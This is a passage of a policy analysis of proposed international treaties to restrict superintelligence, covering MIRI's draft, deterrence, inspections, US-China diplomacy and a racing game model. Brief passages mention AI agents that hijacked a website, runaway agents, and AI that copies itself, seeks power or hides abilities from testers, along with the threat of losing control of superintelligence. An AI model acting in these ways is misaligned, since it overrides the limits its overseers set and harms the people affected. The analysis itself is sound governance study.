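MIRI's draft gives its members far more power than the IAEA has. After finding a violation, the council could demand extra monitoring, make the offending country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", such as cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, a country taking these actions would first have to try sanctions, visa bans, an appeal to the Security Council or similar measures. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, take no territory, and stop once the threat was gone. The other members promise not to retaliate.

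The council acts by consensus, so inspectors could enter a suspected building only if both the United States and China agreed. A member could attack without the council's permission, but it would need "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence or about to start. The draft presumes that aim whenever an unauthorised training run exceeds the limits. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could presumably each block a finding against themselves.

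Scher and colleagues made the threat explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but a strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Force is therefore a more believable threat against small countries than against the two most likely to build superintelligence.

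MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, in which former rivals unite against an urgent common threat. The comparison explains why members might share intelligence and accept the use of force. It fits enforcement less well, because such coalitions usually face an outside enemy, while the two leading members of this agreement are also the most likely to violate it.

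In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who has since joined Meta, propose relying on deterrence. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain complete dominance, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government could start with spying and covert interference in a training run, then turn to cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to missiles. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke each response, and to build data centres far from cities.

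This approach needs no votes, budget or vetoes, has no agreement for a country to leave, and could operate even if talks fail. But nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone can see, whereas this kind requires a government to act before a dangerous system exists, so the government has to judge its rival's progress correctly. Even METR's staff, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate the company's acceleration only roughly. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less, so its government could attack too early or too late.

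Sabotage also only delays a project, because engineers can rebuild a data centre and the model's weights and code may survive elsewhere. Deterrence could postpone superintelligence as long as the threats remained believable, but it includes no agreed way to decide when building superintelligence would be safe.

### What a country gets for joining

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire any. In return they got help with civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. The world has survived these four additional nuclear powers, but a single failure of an AI treaty might be fatal to it if the campaigners are right about superintelligence.

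MIRI proposes a similar exchange. Members could keep running existing models and would normally get approval to sell each other AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would get neither chips nor the machines that make them. Members of the Montreal Protocol also banned trade in the restricted chemicals with non-members, and richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol.

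Trade restrictions suit AI because so few companies make advanced chips. But they might backfire, since a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them. MIRI's draft contains no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's fund, although Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to permitted AI infrastructure.

A joint laboratory would share benefits more directly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it and share what it produced. The usual model for such a project is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where each member state has one vote and pays according to its national income. But CERN publishes its results, while this laboratory would have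 to keep its most important work secret, perhaps even from some of the governments paying for it.

The consortium would end the race between companies, but it would also concentrate the most dangerous research in one place. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, an international team could lose control of it just as a company could. The consortium therefore makes more sense after a ban than in place of one. ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, would first prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build stable international oversight, and only then develop transformative AI under human control.

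### Leaving, and lifting the ban

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave with 90 days' notice, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months'. MIRI's draft agreement would require 12 months' notice. During that time, a departing country would have to hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. After leaving, it would still be a legitimate target for the draft's Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

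A small country might scrap its chips on leaving the agreement, but it is hard to imagine the United States scrapping millions of them. If it refused, the other members would have no safe way to force it. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to leaving are difficult in practice, citing North Korea as an example. They suggest that the two powers could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or keep important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could seize it. Either arrangement would make leaving harder, but it would also expose each economy to its rival in a crisis.

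Hunt also cites a nuclear treaty from the 1980s, presumably the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. It had no expiry date, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. A treaty can work for decades and still end when one side stops trusting the other. Countries would have less warning after an AI treaty ended than after a missile treaty ended, because new missiles take time to build and the chips would already be in place.

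MIRI's draft has no expiry date and no article on when to lift the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting them elsewhere in their report. Alignment researchers would need a record of success lasting years and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse, and perhaps a cautious development project under global monitoring. In practice the council would decide, and the United States and China could together lift the ban over everyone else's objections. Either could also keep it in force indefinitely by refusing to agree. The draft does not require public consent for lifting the ban, which the Statement on Superintelligence calls for.

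### Starting with a few countries

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how governments might adopt the full draft in stages. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips at home and promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. After that, they would negotiate verifiable limits, test the inspections together and bring in other countries.

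ControlAI's ideas about institutions have changed. A draft treaty that Miotti co-wrote, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have halted dangerous AI development worldwide and started talks on an international agency to enforce the limit. It left the agency's voting rules and funding to those talks. In September 2026, Miotti instead proposed agreements between pairs of countries, with no global regulator. A few willing governments can agree faster than 190 can. But separate agreements have no common inspectorate, and countries might interpret the same limit differently unless they also agree on who settles disputes.

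Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they think the next country would take perhaps two years to catch up. A coalition without China would therefore have little time to recruit it unless export controls slowed Chinese companies.

Countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands could also form a coalition without either superpower. They have some leverage, since ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture chips, is Dutch. Forethought, a research group, expects American companies to develop superintelligence. It suggests that friendly democracies instead use America's need for help against China to secure a share of the gains. This is sensible advice if the United States can control what it builds, but otherwise its allies would have helped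 cause a disaster.

The Montreal Protocol offers a way to start with a small group of countries without penalising the first to join. It took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the restricted chemicals. An AI treaty could set a similar condition based on computing power. This would protect early members, but no group could reach two-thirds without the United States, which would therefore control when the treaty took effect.

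The table compares the main designs. A dash marks a point that the proposal leaves open.

| Design | Who decides | Who can veto | Who pays | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | United States and China, by consensus | Either of them | Council members | 12 months' notice; gives up or disables large clusters and chip-making machines |
| International Superintelligence Agency | Conference with one vote per country; council of 15, mostly by majority | Nobody | All members, on a scale derived from the United Nations' | Not covered by the article that sets up the agency |
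| IAEA, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Board of 35, mostly by majority | Nobody on the board; permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions | All members, on a scale based on the United Nations' | Three months' notice to leave the treaty |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member states | — | Member states | — |
| ControlAI's 2026 coalition | Each government, through agreements with others | Each government, over its own commitments | — | — |
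| Deterrence without a treaty | Each government alone | Nobody | Each government, for its own forces | Nothing to leave |

### A suspected data centre

Suppose satellite images and electricity records suggest that a member country with no seat on either council has an unregistered site with 10,000 chips. To see how much the delays matter, assume a prohibited training run starts on the day the evidence arrives.

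Under MIRI's draft, the technical body passes all the information it has to the United States and China. They can order an inspection immediately if both agree, but they have no deadline for deciding. Once they order one, the country being inspected has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Meanwhile, officials from a member country may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the team, normally from a list prepared in advance.

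The two powers might prefer to ask for an explanation first. The accused country would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the council ordered an inspection as soon as the five days ended, inspectors would enter on the sixth day.

The International Superintelligence Agency would try to reach consensus for up to 24 hours and then vote. If all 15 council members took part, eight votes would be enough. If access also took 24 hours, inspectors would arrive on the second day.

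| Procedure | Who orders the inspection | Earliest entry | Operations performed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, immediate inspection | United States and China together | Day 1 | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| MIRI's draft, explanation first | United States and China together | Day 6 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| International Superintelligence Agency | Majority of the council | Day 2 | 6.9 × 10²³ |

Inspectors would arrive before the run passed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations unless they waited for an explanation. But in practice, the site might have been running for months before anyone noticed. Arriving quickly would then matter less for stopping the run than for preventing staff from copying the model and moving it.

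If inspectors found a violation, the United States and China could order the country to surrender the chips. If it refused, they could impose sanctions and eventually use force. The agency's council would report the violation to the conference of all members, which meets once a year unless somebody calls a special session. The agency could inspect quickly, but it might therefore take much longer to agree on a response.

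Now suppose the site is in China. Under MIRI's draft, China could lawfully veto the inspection. The United States would then have to tolerate the site or act alone, and it might be wrong about what the building contains. Without the veto, the agency could order the inspection over China's objection. Chinese guards could still turn the inspectors away, but that would break the treaty, and every member would know it. This is the main advantage of removing the veto, but China and the United States might refuse to join an agency that could overrule them.

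### Could the body itself become oppressive?

Under MIRI's draft, an international body would monitor the world's large chip clusters, decide which AI research is legal and keep track of researchers. Dean Ball worries about this kind of power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse parts of their plan, but they consider the present course more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

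That is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, because the monitoring would begin immediately, while the concentration of power it is meant to prevent might never happen.

The draft contains some safeguards. The head of the technical body could serve at most two four-year terms, and the council could dismiss them sooner. Members could not access one another's models without the owner's permission. The research ban would exempt applications such as drug discovery and robots designed for particular tasks. Scher and colleagues also suggest transparency measures to prevent governments from abusing their new powers at home.

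These rules mainly protect governments and companies from foreign interference. A researcher whose work the technical body had prohibited could ask it to clarify or change its definitions, but the draft provides no independent court for appeals. It also leaves punishment to each country, so the same offence could lead to a fine in one and a long prison sentence in another. Test results would be secret by default, which keeps dangerous information from spreading but makes it harder for the public to judge whether the restrictions are still necessary. *A Narrow Path* proposes an international tribunal separate from the bodies that make the rules and do the research.

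The two council members, the United States and China, could also use the treaty to protect their industries. Both would have to approve any sale of chip-making machines between treaty members. They are supposed to consider only the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the treaty, but either could veto a sale to stop another country from building a competing chip industry, and nobody could overrule it. A 15-member council would make this harder, though powerful countries could still press smaller ones for their votes.

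Companies might influence the technical body too, because it would need to hire people who understand frontier AI, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. It could require inspectors to sell their shares and wait several years before returning to the industry. Those rules would reduce conflicts of interest but make it harder to recruit the best people. The IAEA has faced a milder version of this problem. Many nuclear experts also come from the industry it inspects, but civil nuclear technology changes slowly, so an expert who left the industry ten years ago can still be a good inspector, while an AI expert who left two years ago may be out of date.

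## Whether the United States and China would agree

An agreement to restrict superintelligence would need both the United States and China, because companies in one country could keep developing it if only the other restricted it. Both governments say people should stay in control of AI. In 2026 they agreed to discuss its risks and warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has publicly offered to limit the capabilities of its own companies' models.

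### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The latest talks took place alongside trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The talks did not cover chip export controls. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", though diplomats often use "candid" when they have disagreed.

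Trump and Xi approved the alert channel at the White House later that week. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Despite its name, the dialogue covers AI in general. The White House said both leaders agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still called it a "dialogue on AI", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

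A direct channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But a government can only warn the other about incidents it knows of. OpenAI officials knew for weeks before the public did that their agents had hijacked a German website, and no federal law required them to tell the government. The channel will work better if both countries require their companies to report incidents quickly.

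Bessent described the dialogue's aims on 10 November, in remarks that The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the same gathering to oppose global rules that could constrain AI. It is unclear whether officials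 held the separate exchange that was due by then.

The most specific result may concern weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such an agreement would go further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account in the same article mentions only human control in general, so Beijing may not think it has promised anything new. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, which other reports of the summit do not confirm.

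### Proposals at the United Nations

On 23 September, France convened a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI, where industry speakers asked for common standards and better information. Altman came closest to asking for a prohibition when he said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He did not say who should judge the evidence.

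Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, so a new ban would add little by itself, but it could add more if governments also agreed to make AI companies block requests for help making them. Amodei also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, which is closer to what a treaty on superintelligence would need.

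Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident, because without one an alert channel might carry too many warnings or too few. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do. He told the council his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

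The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected "a global regulatory scheme" and said the United Nations should help countries share good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted countries to cooperate more closely and "attach equal importance to development and security". The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member of the United Nations, but the United States and China can each veto them.

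China is more open to international rules than the United States, but its support has limits. Before a meeting of the UN General Assembly, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the call, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

### What China says it wants

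Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It called for human control of AI, safety tests matched to a system's risk, and an equal right for every country to develop the technology. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries and the use of supply restrictions to hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. China offered help with infrastructure and training to poorer countries, which have little say in American plans.

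These proposals would give China more influence over the rules, but none of them would cap the capability of frontier models. Guo said in September that China wanted to uphold "the UN's role as the main channel" for governing AI, and that it was also willing to continue talks with Washington. A treaty run by the United States and China alone, like the one MIRI drafted, would fit American practice better than it would fit China's stated preference, though it would give China a veto.

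China is also suspicious of American requests to slow down. Its foreign ministry said in September that American warnings about rapid development would only disrupt efforts at global governance, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*. Omdia, a technology research firm, thinks Beijing sees the warnings as an attempt to secure an American advantage. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether cooperating would help reduce a shared danger or help a competitor stay ahead, since Amodei wants Washington to seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

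Some senior Chinese scientists support limits on AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2024 statement with Western researchers. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that they wanted a ban on AI that copies itself, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks autonomously or hides its abilities from testers. These behaviors resemble the precursors in the British and American bills. The signatures show that fear of losing control of AI extends beyond the West, but they do not commit the Chinese government.

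Chinese academics quoted in the press put more weight on carrying out what the leaders have already agreed. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should communicate more and put the leaders' understandings into practice. *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, a Hindustan Times column, reported little optimism in Beijing and Shanghai about "bold new principles of AI governance". Experts there suspected that mutual distrust was too deep.

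### Burnham's call for a global pact

Britain has offered to mediate. On 30 November Andy Burnham asked countries to unite behind one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his government lists four guardrails for the agreement:

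- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts could work inside AI companies, according to the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne published. In Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister calls the principles "the start of a conversation about global guardrails". They don't yet bind anyone, and they don't set a capability limit, create an inspectorate or specify a penalty. G20 declarations are not legally binding either, so each government would have to write the guardrails into its own law. Britain has not done that, and for now Burnham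 is asking companies to be transparent and offering them testing by the AI Security Institute.

Unlike the ban in Alex Sobel's bill, the compact would allow a system of any capability as long as people could control it. How much this differs from a ban in practice depends on whether developers must prove control in advance. The institute wrote to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A government that required proof of control before development would therefore have to forbid such systems for now. If it instead assumed that developers were in control until something went wrong, it would forbid almost nothing in advance.

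VandeHei and Allen report that Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call the same day and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed those in his own committee's report. Neither the United States nor China is among the compact's announced supporters. Both could probably accept the principle, since Xi and Bessent have each said much the same. The third guardrail will be harder to agree on, because Trump opposes international control of AI and any government may object to outsiders inspecting its companies.

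Time is also short. The G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham admits the world cannot wait that long. The swarm that Amodei feared in September could arrive before that meeting if his forecast of 6 to 12 months is right. The AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before this month's G20 meeting in Miami, where Trump and Xi may also meet.

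### Why a government might race anyway

A simple game, with payoffs invented for illustration, shows why two governments might both want restraint and still fail to achieve it. Each can hold back or race to build superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 4. If either races, the superintelligence escapes control with probability *q*, in which case both get −20, even if only one raced. If it stays under control, a government that raced alone gets 10 and the other gets −5, but if both raced, each gets 2.

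One state's expected payoffs are:

| Its choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −5(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = −5 − 15*q* |
| Race | 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q* | 2(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 2 − 22*q* |

A state gains by breaking mutual restraint only if 10 − 30*q* is greater than 4, which means *q* is below 0.2. If its rival is already racing, it does better by racing too whenever 2 − 22*q* is greater than −5 − 15*q*, which is true for any *q* below 1. A government that thinks disaster is likely would still race if it were sure its rival would not stop, because it faces the danger either way and racing at least keeps it from being left behind.

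Below 20%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had held back. Above 20%, each would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. If *p* is the chance that the other state keeps its word, holding back is the better choice when:

*p* > 7(1 − *q*) / (1 + 23*q*)

| Chance of losing control (*q*) | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Trust needed to hold back (*p*) |
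|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −0.2 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 4 | −2.4 | 100% |
| 30% | 1 | −4.6 | 62% |
| 50% | −5 | −9 | 28% |

The more a government fears losing control of AI, the less it needs to trust its rival in order to hold back. But both governments have to be worried for either to hold back. If Beijing put the risk at 30% and Washington put it at 10%, Washington would race, and Beijing would race in response. Trump has called talk of AI's risk to humanity a hoax. If he means it, no Chinese promise would make him hold back in this game, and Chinese leaders who believed him would have no reason to hold back either.

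Verification can help even when both governments think the risk of losing control is low, and it doesn't have to catch every violation. Suppose a state that cheats has a chance *d* of being caught early enough for the other to join the race. At a 10% risk, cheating earns 7 if it succeeds and −0.2 if it fails, an average of 7 − 7.2*d*. Keeping the agreement earns 4, so it is the better choice once *d* exceeds about 42%. If neither government fears losing control at all, *d* has to be at least 75%.

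### What the game leaves out

The results depend on the assumed payoffs. If each state loses 100 instead of 20 when control is lost, racing alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 5.5%. A government that treats human extinction as immeasurably bad would hold back at an even lower risk, provided it trusted the other side.

Another assumption of the game is that a second racer adds no danger. If each project has an independent chance *q* of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − *q*)², or 64% at *q* = 0.4. Joining the race then has an expected payoff of −12.1, compared with −11 for staying out, so a government would do better to let its rival race alone. With these payoffs, staying out is better once each project's risk exceeds about 32%. Competition might also make both projects more careless, which would strengthen the case for staying out.

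Real governments have more choices than racing and stopping. They can slow down, share safety research, sabotage a rival or promise to share the benefits. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so a government that cheats on AI may face consequences in trade or arms control. The game treats each country as one decision-maker, but American companies can press for a faster race than voters want, and the Chinese government has to consider local officials and companies too. A third country could also break an agreement even if both powers kept it.

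The United States and China are also not in equal positions. A government that expects to win the race has less to gain from a deal that benefits both sides equally. The size of the US lead therefore affects whether the United States would agree, as well as how long it could pause without falling behind.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Trump told the United Nations in September that America was "leading now over China by a lot", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months. He has an interest in the answer, because his case for both pacing and export controls is stronger if America's lead is big enough to use but could still be lost.

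Independent estimates are close to the lower end of his range. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, on an index of many benchmarks. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would take about six months to catch up. The gap in released models seems to have been quite small in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost equalled the best American models.

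The real lead may be longer. Comparisons like Epoch's use models the public can test, but METR found that Anthropic had three it had not released. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of a developer that copies its rivals. In February Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using fake accounts to train models on Claude's answers. A company that learned this way could follow the leader closely but find it much harder to overtake.

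A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability when the speed of progress changes. If American progress is now twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, a seven-month gap represents as much progress as a 14-month gap did before. But Chinese companies may also be using AI to speed up their research, and no outside evaluator has published a comparable study of a Chinese company.

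The American lead over China sets a rough limit on how long the United States could slow down by itself. Suppose both countries have been advancing at the same speed, and American companies then halve theirs while Chinese companies continue as before. A 6-month lead would last a year, and a 12-month lead would last two years. The United States could therefore slow down without China's agreement if researchers need only a little more time to make AI safe, but no plausible lead is long enough if they need a decade.

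### Would export controls help or prevent an agreement?

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to try to lengthen its lead in AI. Until November, Chinese companies could get around some of these export controls by renting computing power abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies based in the United States are exempt. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

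China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Beijing also called the curbs "economic coercion". He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington should take concrete steps to address "the negative factors it has introduced".

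The controls probably slow Chinese developers. Chinese officials say publicly that they have no interest in American chips and that the restrictions speed up China's drive for self-reliance. But analysts privately told the Hindustan Times columnist that Chinese AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips, because China cannot make enough advanced ones. The analysts' remarks are better evidence than the official statements because they were made in private and go against their own side, although the columnist does not name the analysts.

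Amodei argues that a slower rival gives American developers more time to be careful. But if they use that time to build faster rather than to improve safety, the controls only widen the gap. In the game's terms, controls make a race less attractive to China and more attractive to the United States, so they could make China more willing to accept restraint and the United States less willing.

Export controls on chips could also make an agreement harder to verify and negotiate. If the controls push China to build a large chip industry of its own, inspectors will have many more factories to watch, and the United States will have less to offer in return.

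The United States can now offer China access to chips. MIRI's draft treaty would normally let members buy chips from each other, and Washington could ease its export controls in stages as China accepted limits and inspections. But chips already delivered would keep working if the deal collapsed. Checking their locations remotely and delivering them in small batches would reduce the loss, though China would then depend on a supply that the United States could cut off.

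CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better chips have surpassed them. He did not make this conditional on any limit to AI, so Washington would give up leverage without gaining anything on safety. Older chips may still be dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a Blackwell chip will be 9 times as useful for reproducing today's models in two years, and 27 times as useful in three.

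Trump may not control this decision for long. Members of Congress are considering stricter limits on chips and chip-making equipment. The columnist expects that if American politicians slow their own companies, they will try to impose a matching slowdown on China to avoid accusations of handing it a victory. They could use controls to do this without Beijing's consent, at least while China still needs foreign chips. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that "the room for Trump to deliver whatever he promised has declined after the midterms". If Congress writes the controls into law, a president would need its approval to trade them away, and China would have less reason to make concessions to him.

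The dispute over chips has not stopped the talks so far. CNA reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen or in China's account of the meeting, and the leaders discussed AI safety. But an alert channel and an exchange of testing methods require each side to give up very little. A limit on training would determine which country's companies could use their chips and for what, so negotiators could hardly avoid discussing export controls.
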